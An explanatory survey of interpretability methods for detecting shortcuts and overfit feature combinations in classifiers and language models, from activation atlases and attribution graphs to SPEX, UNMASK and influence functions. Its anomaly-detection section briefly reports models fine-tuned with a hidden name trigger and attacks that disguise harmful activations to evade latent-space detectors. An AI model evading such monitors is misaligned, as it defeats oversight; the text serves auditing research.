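Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped the activations of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into classes such as "fireboat" and "grey whale". They ran a million training images through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each. A program then placed these activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, the program averaged the activations, generated a picture that would produce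 roughly that average, and estimated which class the activations supported most. The resulting map shows small synthetic pictures, with animal heads in one area and fruit in another.

Some combinations are easy to read from such a map. In a middle layer, the pictures that supported "fireboat" showed windows, cranes and water. Windows alone supported "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat", so the network apparently needs the cranes and water to recognise a fireboat.

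To compare two similar classes, the researchers arranged the pictures by which class each supported more. One picture that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". The mistake therefore probably depends on both the whale's surroundings and a small amount of the baseball pattern.

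Another comparison suggested that noodles helped the network to tell a wok from a frying pan. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks, which would make this an ordinary shortcut. They tested ten pasted objects on 1,000 photographs each, and the network switched to the class they had predicted for about two in five photographs. This rose to about one in two when they chose the best corner and size for the object.

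The discovery depended on people recognising each combination at a glance, as a picture. Comparing the classes for two sea animals also made a baseball stand out, and the researchers could test their guess just by pasting one object into a photograph. Text has no obvious equivalent of the synthetic pictures, and a language model's answers don't fall into a fixed list of classes to compare.

An atlas also shows only the combinations in its sample. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that it loses the structure of how neurons combine, and so does little to help people think of new combinations. Averaging also hides rare combinations. If one of the 1,000 sets of activations in a cell is strange, the picture for that cell will hardly change.

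### Replacing part of a language model with a readable copy

For language models, Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another as a model answers a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which begins by building a more readable stand-in for the model.

A language model alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token. The stand-in keeps the attention layers and replaces the MLPs with a "cross-layer transcoder". An SAE rewrites activations at one point in a model, while a transcoder learns to predict what the MLPs will output from what goes into them. It therefore imitates a step of the computation. If *x* is the input at layer *ℓ*, the transcoder computes its features'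 activations *a* and its prediction *ŷ* of the MLP's output as

*a*ˡ = JumpReLU(*E*ˡ *x*ˡ)

*ŷ*ˡ = Σ *D*ᵏˡ *a*ᵏ, summed over all layers *k* up to *ℓ*

JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The matrix *E* holds the directions that the features read, and *D* holds the directions they write. Each feature reads at one layer but can write to every later one, so a single feature can replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers. Training penalises prediction errors and the number of active features, much as it does for an SAE. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features.

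The stand-in is imperfect. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore fix the attention patterns at the original model's values and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong. The corrected stand-in then gives the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

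These corrections also make it easy to compute the links between features. If feature *s* has activation *aₛ* and the weight from *s* to *t* is *w*ₛₜ, the link's strength is

*A*ₛₜ = *aₛ* *w*ₛₜ

The total input to *t* is the sum of its incoming links, and *t* activates if this total exceeds its threshold. Suppose a "suspicious invoice" feature receives 1.2 from "invoice", 0.5 from "new supplier" and −0.3 from "known bank account". Its total input is 1.4, and a reader can see how much each feature contributed.

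Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A pruning program removes those with little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links may remain. People then label the features and group those with the same role, which the researchers could not automate well.

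### How Claude adds 36 and 59

One of the clearest graphs comes from the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The researchers examined an ordinary skill and planted no fault, as in the arithmetic study by Nikankin and colleagues. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a square, with one number on each axis. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one for numbers with particular last digits as a grid of dots.

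Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the graph as two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that works out its last digit. On the first path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is about 92". On the second, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95. Ameisen and colleagues divide the full, less tidy graph into three paths, with a medium-precision path between the other two.

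The feature for "6 and 9" is a conjunction, and a short argument shows why the model needs an intermediate step like this. Suppose a feature adds a number *p*(*x*) for the first digit to a number *q*(*y*) for the second, and activates if the total exceeds zero. Then

[*p*(1) + *q*(4)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(3)] = [*p*(1) + *q*(3)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(4)]

If the feature activates for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right is positive. The feature must also activate for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, for much the same reason that a single threshold cannot compute XOR.

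To check the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of certain features in Claude itself and watched the output. Reversing "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, when by the same reasoning it should have given 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

The researchers also made many mistakes when they labelled these features from ordinary text alone. For example, they mistook a "6 and 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because of the text that followed it. They could correct this label because the 10,000 sums show everything the feature does in two-digit addition. Nobody can list all the cases for a feature about invoices or suppliers, so a reviewer could easily mistake a conjunction for a simpler feature.

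In another test, the feature was more general than its role in sums suggests. It also activated in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, just before the year 1995. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the model was adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded, which ended in 9. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 and 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. A reviewer who saw only a list of citations might well have rejected the feature as a coincidence of the training data.

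### What the graphs cost and leave out

According to Anthropic, understanding a graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. At three hours per prompt, a full-time analyst could study about 670 prompts a year and learn something useful about roughly 170. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library and a website for exploring the graphs, so anyone can now try this on some public models.

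The stand-in leaves out several parts of the computation. Even with 30 million features, its predictions for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised error of about 22%. The graph shows the missing part as unexplained error terms. In one prompt, which used scrambled spelling to disguise a request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. This is worrying for an auditor, because overfit features are likely to cause trouble on strange inputs.

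The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one token instead of another. When Claude correctly chose option B in a question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed information moving from option B to the answer, but not how the model identified B as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain attention through pairs of features.

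The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, which can hide rules such as "invoice, but not on a Monday". Suppose the email filter's "fraud" feature computes this rule by subtracting "Monday" from "invoice". For an invoice sent on a Tuesday, the graph would show only a link from "invoice" to "fraud", because "Monday" is inactive. For an invoice sent on a Monday, "fraud" is inactive, so the graph would normally leave it out, and the reader would see nothing wrong in either graph.

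Ameisen and colleagues found one rule of this kind by comparing a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Claude's features for being unable to answer are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. An auditor could compare a Monday invoice with a Tuesday one in the same way, but would first have to suspect that the weekday mattered.

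Finally, the stand-in may work differently from the model. When the researchers disturbed both in the same way, the effects were similar in the next layer, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew in later layers. Lindsey and colleagues warn that an audit with this method would very probably miss important computations, so finding no problems would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

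### Measuring an interaction

Other methods estimate directly whether the effect of one feature depends on another. Let *f* be the model's output, such as the score for "fraud". The interaction between features A and B is

*I* = *f*(both) − *f*(A only) − *f*(B only) + *f*(neither)

The interaction between features A and B is the difference between the effect of adding A when B is present, *f*(both) − *f*(B only), and its effect when B is absent, *f*(A only) − *f*(neither). If the two effects are equal, the interaction is zero.

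| Rule | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A AND B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A but not B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| A XOR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

XOR has the largest interaction, 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Redundant cues, which SHIFT's ranking can miss, behave like OR and have an interaction of −1, so the measure detects them too. "A but not B" also has an interaction of −1, so an analyst needs all four outputs to identify the rule.

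The result also depends on how the analyst measures the output. Suppose two cues each add 2 to the log-odds of fraud, starting from −4. On that scale the interaction is zero. But the probability of fraud is about 0.02 with neither cue, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both, so the two cues together raise it by 0.28 more than the sum of their separate effects. A network that only adds up weak cues can therefore seem to combine them in a special way when the analyst measures probability.

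### Searching without testing every group

The four outputs are easy to obtain for one pair, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds the important groups without testing them all, for inputs with up to about 1,000 parts. In its experiments, the parts were mostly words or sentences in a prompt rather than a model's internal features.

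One example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give both "never" and "fails" credit for the positive tone. SPEX identifies the pair, because the two words are positive only together.

SPEX writes the model's output as a sum with one term for every possible group of parts. If *n*(*k*) is the number of members of group *k* that are present, then

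*f* = Σ (−1)ⁿ⁽ᵏ⁾ *F*(*k*)

Each term changes sign when one member of its group appears or disappears. With two features, the coefficient *F* for the pair is a quarter of the interaction *I*. For example, XOR equals ½ − ½(−1)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of features present. With more features, the pair's coefficient is a quarter of the average interaction over all settings of the other features.

A text of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, but Kang and colleagues rely on nearly all of them being close to zero. This is the sparsity assumption, and it allows a search in three steps:

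1. The program blanks out words in carefully chosen patterns and records the model's output for each. The patterns sort the coefficients into a few hundred bins, and each bin reveals only the sum of its contents. Because large coefficients are rare, many bins contain just one.
2. To identify the group in such a bin, the program repeats the patterns with certain words switched from present to absent or the reverse. The bin's value changes sign if an odd number of the switched words belong to the group.
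3. The program works out the group from these sign changes. It chooses the switched words using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. The number of switches therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of words.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX by using it to predict the model's output on 10,000 new random patterns of blanks. On long texts, its predictions were up to about 20% better than those of methods that score each part separately. For one question with 128 sentences of background, the group of three sentences that SPEX ranked as most important matched the three that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

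Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on a mistake that looks like overfitting. In an altered version of the trolley problem, an ethical puzzle, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered as though there were a reason 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a group of four words that pushed the model towards this answer: both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. The finding is consistent with that explanation but is far from proof, because a model that answered correctly would also need these words to interpret the question.

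SPEX still needs tens of thousands of model runs for each input. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by using a second regularity. In the paper's tests, when a large group of features was important, smaller groups within it usually were too. If three words interacted strongly, for instance, most of the pairs among them did too. On average, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member from an important group were also important.

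ProxySPEX therefore fits decision trees to the model's outputs and reads the interactions from the trees. A decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time, using whichever split most improves its predictions. This works for AND, because knowing A alone helps to predict the answer. With a pure XOR of two independent features that are each present half the time, the answer is "yes" half the time whether or not A is present, so the first split doesn't help and the tree can easily miss the rule. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that their method does worse when interactions lack this nested structure.

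They also applied it inside a model, treating the attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the features and switching off random subsets while the model answered history questions. Using the interactions to choose which heads to remove preserved more accuracy than scoring each head separately. An auditor could in principle treat active SAE features the same way.

However, each explanation applies only to the prompt it explains. The methods can show that an invoice and its date interact in one email, but someone has to choose the email. Both teams also acknowledge that people find interactions hard to interpret.

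### Reading the weights instead

A model's weights are the same for every input, so an analyst can study them without an example of the fault. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe SAE features from the weights, without example texts or a language model to write descriptions. They compare each feature's read direction with the model's representation of every input token, and its write direction with that of every output token. One feature in Gemma-2-9B, for example, promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and similar words.

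Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models promoted a clear cluster of tokens, by a standard they set themselves. They tested this by ablating such features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and measuring how much the score of each feature's top token changed. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, the score changed more than when they ablated another feature of similar strength in the same layer. Many of the remaining features may have roles that can't be seen in single tokens, such as directing attention.

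To find combinations, an analyst has to look at the weights between features. In Ameisen and colleagues' stand-in, the direct weight from feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

*V*ₛₜ = *dₛ* · *eₜ*

where *dₛ* is the total direction that *s* writes before *t* reads, and *eₜ* is the direction that *t* reads. A table of these weights would seem to show which features combine in "fraud", whatever the input.

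The difficulty is interference. Because of superposition, features share the same space, so almost any two have a weight between them, even if they never occur together and the weight never affects the model's answer. Some of these accidental weights are large. Among a million unrelated features in 2,304 dimensions, about 60 would by chance have a cosine beyond ±0.083 with any given direction. A genuine link with a cosine of 0.05 would rank below roughly 16,000 accidental ones. When the researchers listed the strongest weights for a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

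Their remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often the features are active together:

*V*ₛₜ × E[*aₛ* *aₜ*] / E[*aₜ*]

Here E is the average over a large sample of text. If two features never occur together, the result is zero. Many more of the top connections for the game feature then made sense. The researchers also got clear results by studying only the features active in addition problems.

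This correction can hide links that matter in an audit of overfit features. It removes a link between two features that are never active together in the sample, even though that link could still cause a mistake if they are active together after release. It also hides rare combinations. If feature *s* is active in one of every 10,000 cases where "fraud" is active, always at strength 1, a weight of 5 shrinks to 0.0005, which ranks below a weight of 0.01 from a feature that is active half the time. And if one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are rarely active together, so the correction hides that link too. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the problem with suppression and call their measure an imperfect solution.

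### Flagging unfamiliar processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection does not require anyone to understand how features combine. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). The developer collects trusted inputs on which the model behaves well and records what happens inside the model as it processes them. A detector then flags any new input that the model seems to process differently, even if its answer looks normal.

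A simple detector measures how far the activations *h* are from those on trusted inputs, using the Mahalanobis distance:

*d*² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)

The vector *μ* is the average of the trusted activations, and the matrix Σ records how much they vary and which ones vary together. Suppose the values of "invoice" and "Monday" have a correlation of 0.98 in trusted emails. An email where both are one standard deviation above average has a distance of about 1. If "invoice" is one standard deviation above average and "Monday" is one below, the distance is 10. The detector flags this combination even though each value is ordinary and no one specified weekdays as something to check.

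This version can still miss combinations of three features. Suppose each of three features appears in half of the trusted emails and no two are correlated, but every trusted email has an odd number of them. An email with two of them would break the pattern, yet its distance would be the same as that of every trusted email, because Σ contains only pairwise relationships.

Early tests used planted behaviour. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their anomaly detector distinguished untruthful from truthful behaviour with a score above 0.9, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A single name that always triggers the errors is probably much easier to detect than a rare combination of ordinary features.

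Tools do worse when somebody is trying to avoid detection. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that attackers could make harmful behaviour look normal to several kinds of detector, including ones that flag unusual activations. Ordinary overfit features do not adapt to evade detectors.

A more basic problem is that the trusted inputs may contain shortcuts too. If the email filter has always classified invoices by their date, doing so is normal for it. The detector might flag a legitimate Tuesday invoice because the combination is new, but it would also flag many other new combinations that the filter handles correctly. Someone would have to check the filter's answer for each one.

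## Can the training data reveal which features are overfit?

The email filter learned its Monday rule from its training emails, where the pattern is easy to find. Anyone who counts the invoices by weekday will see that the genuine ones arrive on Mondays. An auditor can therefore start from the training data instead of the model, list the patterns that could mislead a model, and then test whether this model learned them.

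Testing the model matters as much as listing the candidate features, because a correlation in the training data shows only that the model could have overfit to a feature. With Spanish and code, for example, an auditor with only the training data would have listed both features, but the model used the language.

### Tagging text with SAE features

An analyst can count invoices by weekday only after thinking to check weekdays. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this limitation by tagging documents with SAE features. They run each document through a "reader", the language model Llama 3.3 70B, and record which entries of an SAE dictionary activate anywhere in the document. The dictionary has 65,536 entries, with descriptions such as "mentions of dogs". The reader can be a different model from the one under audit, because the tags describe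 the data.

To find tags that occur together unusually often, they compute the normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) of each pair:

NPMI(*i*, *j*) = log[P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*) P(*j*))] / −log P(*i*, *j*)

P(*i*) is the share of documents with tag *i*, and P(*i*, *j*) is the share with both tags. The NPMI is 0 if the tags are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose two tags each appear in 100 of 10,000 documents. If they were independent, they would appear together in one document on average. If they appear together in 80, the NPMI is about 0.91.

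The dictionary has about 2 billion pairs of features, and many of the strongest correlations are obvious, such as "dog" with "pet". The researchers therefore keep only pairs whose descriptions differ in meaning and drop tags that concern only grammar or formatting. A person then reads the documents in which the top pairs appear. In *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier account of the same project, Nick and Lily warn that many candidate pairs come from a poor description or from a single word that activates both features.

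To check the method, Jiang and colleagues added texts with known correlations to 10,000 documents. One set was in Croatian with many emojis, another discussed baseball rules in slang, and a third argued for conservative views in an academic style. Relevant pairs appeared among the candidates even when only 10 of the 10,000 texts came from a set. For comparison, the researchers gave a language model the documents in ten batches of 1,000 and asked for up to ten correlations in each. The table shows in how many of the ten batches the model found a planted correlation.

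| Planted correlation | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic style | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The comparison somewhat favours the SAE. Its candidate list counted as a success if it contained a relevant pair, whereas the language model could name only ten correlations per batch. The researchers identified relevant pairs with keywords they had chosen for the purpose, but a person who did not know what to look for would have to notice such a pair among the others.

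### "I hope it is correct"

Jiang and colleagues then looked for correlations in real training data. They sampled 10,000 pairs of prompts and model-written responses from the data used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B into another language model, Tulu-3. Tags for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas) in the prompt correlated with tags for "hope" in the response. When the researchers read the examples, they found maths problems whose answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction to the model that had written the answers. The baseline language model produced 100 hypotheses about the same data, but none described this correlation.

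The correlation in the data did not show what Tulu-3 had learned from it. To find out, the researchers compared prompts whose answers contained the phrase with prompts whose answers did not, and identified five properties that might trigger the phrase. They then had a language model write new problems that varied these properties. Some problems were about maths and others about programming, some had several parts, and some involved a character, as in "Anna buys three apples".

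Tulu-3 used the phrase on the new problems, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model, never did. Problems with several parts and a character triggered it most clearly, including some programming problems, where the phrase doesn't belong. Problems with one part and no character triggered it less. Tulu-3 had therefore learned to respond partly to the form of the question, not only to its subject.

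This is one of the better examples of a pattern that nobody would have thought to look for, and the researchers confirmed it on the model itself. The phrase is harmless, but the same steps could reveal a harmful behavior. But people still made several of the important choices. In another search, which looked for changes between generations of OpenAI's models, about 70 pairs of tags passed the filters, and the researchers chose one to test largely because it interested them.

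The search also covers only pairs, such as one property of the prompt and one of the response. It can't test three properties at once, so the role of "several parts" together with "a character" emerged from the follow-up experiment. Searching for such triples directly would require checking about 47 trillion. A pair search can also miss a combination entirely, as it would in the star and moon pictures, where only the two positions together predicted the label.

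The search also cannot find a property that has no tag in the dictionary. Goodfire, the company that trained this SAE, had removed many features related to harmful content, and an auditor might particularly want those features.

### Patterns that a computer can run

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead uses a language model to propose the patterns, then automatically tests whether a text classifier relies on them. The main experiments used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The researchers tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Earlier work had documented the shortcuts both models use on this task.

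The system starts by showing a language model batches of training examples without their labels. The model proposes surface patterns that seem to recur but are not logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. For example, one checks whether the second sentence contains "not", "never" or another negation. The system can then run every pattern on the whole dataset without further judgement. Of the 625 initial proposals, 172 remained after the system repaired faulty code and merged duplicates.

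Next, statistical tests select the patterns that predict a label. The main measure is the odds ratio, which divides the odds of a label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent. One pattern is "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second. About 83% of the examples with this pattern are contradictions, so the odds of a contradiction are about 4.9. Contradictions make up a third of the balanced data, so the odds without the pattern are about 0.5 and the odds ratio is about 10.

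Testing 172 patterns against three labels takes 516 tests, and about 26 would pass by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The system therefore corrects for the number of tests and requires each result to hold in a separate part of the data. This removes sampling coincidences that would disappear in new data. After further filtering, the system keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns.

The remaining steps examine the classifier. The system looks at examples where the pattern is present but points to the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier gives that label unusually often. If it does, GPT-4o rewrites some examples to remove the pattern without changing how the two sentences relate. The pattern's own code confirms the removal, and a different language model judges whether the relation is still the same. If *x* is the original pair, *x′* the rewritten one and *y* the label that the pattern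 predicts, the effect is

Δ*p* = *p*(*y* | *x′*) − *p*(*y* | *x*)

The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the average Δ*p* is below −3 percentage points. In a check of 100 rewritten examples, 94 kept their correct label.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The table shows five of them.

| Pattern | Predicted label | Odds ratio | Average Δ*p*, in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
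|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence has a negation | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly one sentence has "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" | Contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
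| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | No | No |

Ravuru and Srivastava report that neither model relied on the pattern with the highest odds ratio, but the evidence that the models ignored it is inconclusive. The average drop for this pattern was 7.4 points, which is larger than the drop for two of the patterns that BERT did rely on. The pattern also occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples for a firm result.

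The difference between the two models is more convincing. BERT and RoBERTa had learned from the same data, but RoBERTa's predictions barely changed when the system removed three patterns that BERT used. An auditor who looked only at the data would have given the same warning about both models.

### What the edits can establish about combinations

Four of the ten patterns are conjunctions, with one condition on each sentence, and RoBERTa relied on none of them. Another pattern, "exactly one sentence has 'never', 'none', 'nothing' or 'nowhere'", is an XOR, and both models appeared to rely on it. UNMASK can therefore propose combinations that a search for single words would not express.

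However, the edits do not show that either model computes the XOR. Suppose only the second sentence contains "never". Deleting the word makes the XOR false, but it also removes a negation from the second sentence, which is a strong shortcut by itself. When several patterns are present, the system normally removes them together, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that Δ*p* is therefore only an upper limit on what each one contributes. To separate the two explanations, an auditor could also add "never" to the first sentence while keeping it in the second, which would make the XOR false without removing the negation. This amounts to comparing all four cases, as in the measure of interaction between two features.

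The system also tests only the combinations that the language model proposes, and they have to be fairly common. The researchers used a sample of 5,000 examples, in which a combination that occurs once in 10,000 would probably not appear. The system can't test patterns of topic or style either, because they are hard to write as a short true-or-false test.

### Useful words and harmful shortcuts

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the system to two datasets of film reviews labelled positive or negative. It selected ten patterns from each, mostly lists of words such as "stupid" or "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the 20 patterns occurred often enough to test, and BERT relied on none of them. Removing the words while keeping the opinion changed the predicted probability by less than one percentage point on average.

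The researchers expected this, because such words express what the task is supposed to measure. But BERT could use "stupid" and still produce this result, because a rewritten review that remains negative must express that opinion in other words, and BERT may respond to those. Redundant cues make a single feature look unimportant here, as they do when an analyst ablates features one at a time.

CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, showed the opposite problem. Both models relied on all ten selected patterns. Six of these were lists of words for religious, racial or other groups, and together covered six of the eight groups that the dataset's creators had labelled by hand. Nobody had told the system to look for such groups. The ten single words most strongly linked to toxicity were all insults, so a simple word count would have missed the group words.

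The pattern with the largest effect was a list of insults such as "idiot", and removing it lowered the predicted toxicity by about 67 points. Most people would say an insult is good evidence that a comment is toxic. The system can measure how much a classifier relies on a pattern, but someone still has to decide whether the pattern is sound.

Retraining BERT's last layer on data that balanced nine of the patterns still raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier method that needed hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%.

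### Descriptions of what a classifier heard

A list of true-or-false tests would be hard to write for sound. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) start instead from the moments in a recording that drive a classifier's decision. They built training sets in which every recording of one class also contained another sound. The pairs were applause with laughter, liquid with a woman speaking, birds with wind, cars with a man speaking, and dogs with a clock.

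The classifiers learned four of these five shortcuts, all except the clock. The researchers found this by testing each classifier on recordings with and without the extra sound. They averaged its success rate on the target class with its success rate on all the others, so guessing would score 0.5. For liquid, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when nobody was speaking.

To identify the shortcuts, the pipeline silences different tenth-of-a-second pieces of a recording and estimates how much each piece affects the classifier's answer. It keeps the most important 10% of the recording and prompts six audio-language models to describe it. A text model then condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings into five concepts per class. The pipeline reports a concept only if at least three of the six audio models support it.

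The pipeline reported "laughter" for applause, "male speech" for cars and "speaking" for liquid. For birds, it reported only "continuous sound", so a person would have had to listen to the recordings to recognise the wind. One of the six audio models identified the wind, but the agreement rule discarded this correct answer because the other models did not identify it. The pipeline never named one of the planted sounds for a classifier that had not learned the shortcut.

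For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the pipeline reported "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" as well as "applause". Bolaños and colleagues think the audio models misclassified dense clapping as an explosion and abruptly cut-off music as a beep. They consider the crowd noise and music real patterns in the data that the classifier might have used. An auditor who did not know which sound the researchers had planted would have to investigate all three extra labels.

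Nobody has to supply a list of possible sounds, so the pipeline can report one that the auditor never considered. But it reports each sound separately. If a classifier responded to laughter only when there was also music, the pipeline would report "laughter" and "music" but not that the response to laughter depends on music.

### An earlier version with human labellers

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had people make the judgements that language models make in the newer systems. They searched ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for features that often accompany an object without being part of it, such as fingers next to a sticking plaster.

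The researchers used neurons from a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because such neurons are often easier to interpret. For each class, they multiplied each neuron's average activation by its weight for that class and selected the five neurons with the largest results. Five paid workers then looked at the photographs that activated a neuron most strongly, with the relevant areas highlighted, and decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, another object or the background.

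The study covered 232 classes with five neurons each, for a total of 1,160 class-neuron pairs. The workers judged 160 of these pairs, across 93 classes, to be spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five neurons were spurious. In a second study, workers compared the photographs with the highest and lowest activations among the top 65 for each spurious neuron. In 95% of cases, they agreed that both groups showed the same thing, so a judgement based on five photographs usually applied to many more.

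Singla and Feizi then tested whether ordinary networks relied on the same features, by adding noise to the highlighted areas. If *x* is the photograph, *m* a mask with values near 1 in those areas, and *z* random noise, the altered photograph is

*x* + *σ*(*z* ⊙ *m*)

where ⊙ multiplies the values pixel by pixel and *σ* sets the strength of the noise. One standard network recognised 95.4% of the photographs of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious areas, such as the water, cut its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any part of the bird cut it by at most 4.6.

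The workers did much better than people in most of the experiments on unknown flaws, probably because their question was much easier. They saw the water highlighted and only had to say whether it was part of a duck, so they did not have to discover that a network relied on water. The patterns came from the network's neurons, so nobody needed to think of them in advance.

But the study considered only the five top-ranked of the network's 2,048 neurons for each class. Spurious ones were more common in fourth and fifth place than at the top, so there may be many more among the lower-ranked neurons. Singla and Feizi add that the method may miss properties without a location in the image, such as a person's gender. The method also judges each neuron separately, so the workers would have approved both "dog" and "cat" neurons as parts of the relevant animals, even in a network that labels a dog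 and a cat together as a rifle.

### Tracing an answer back to its examples

An auditor who already has a suspicious output can try to trace it back to the training examples that caused it. The direct way is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, as in Feldman's definition of memorisation. This would take one training run per example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

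Suppose the model's weights *θ* minimise the average loss over *n* training examples. Removing example *z* shifts the minimum slightly, by about

(1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) gives the direction in which the weights would move to increase the loss on *z*. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, and the weights move furthest where it is nearly flat. To find the effect on another input *z′*, we multiply this shift by the gradient for *z′*. Leaving out the factor 1/*n* gives the influence score:

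*I*(*z*, *z′*) = ∇*L*(*z′*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

A large positive score means that the model would do worse on *z′* if it had not been trained on *z*. If the email filter flags a Tuesday invoice as fraudulent, an auditor can use that invoice as *z′*, with "fraudulent" as its label, and look for the training emails with the highest scores. The invoice that an employee mistakenly marked as fraud should be near the top.

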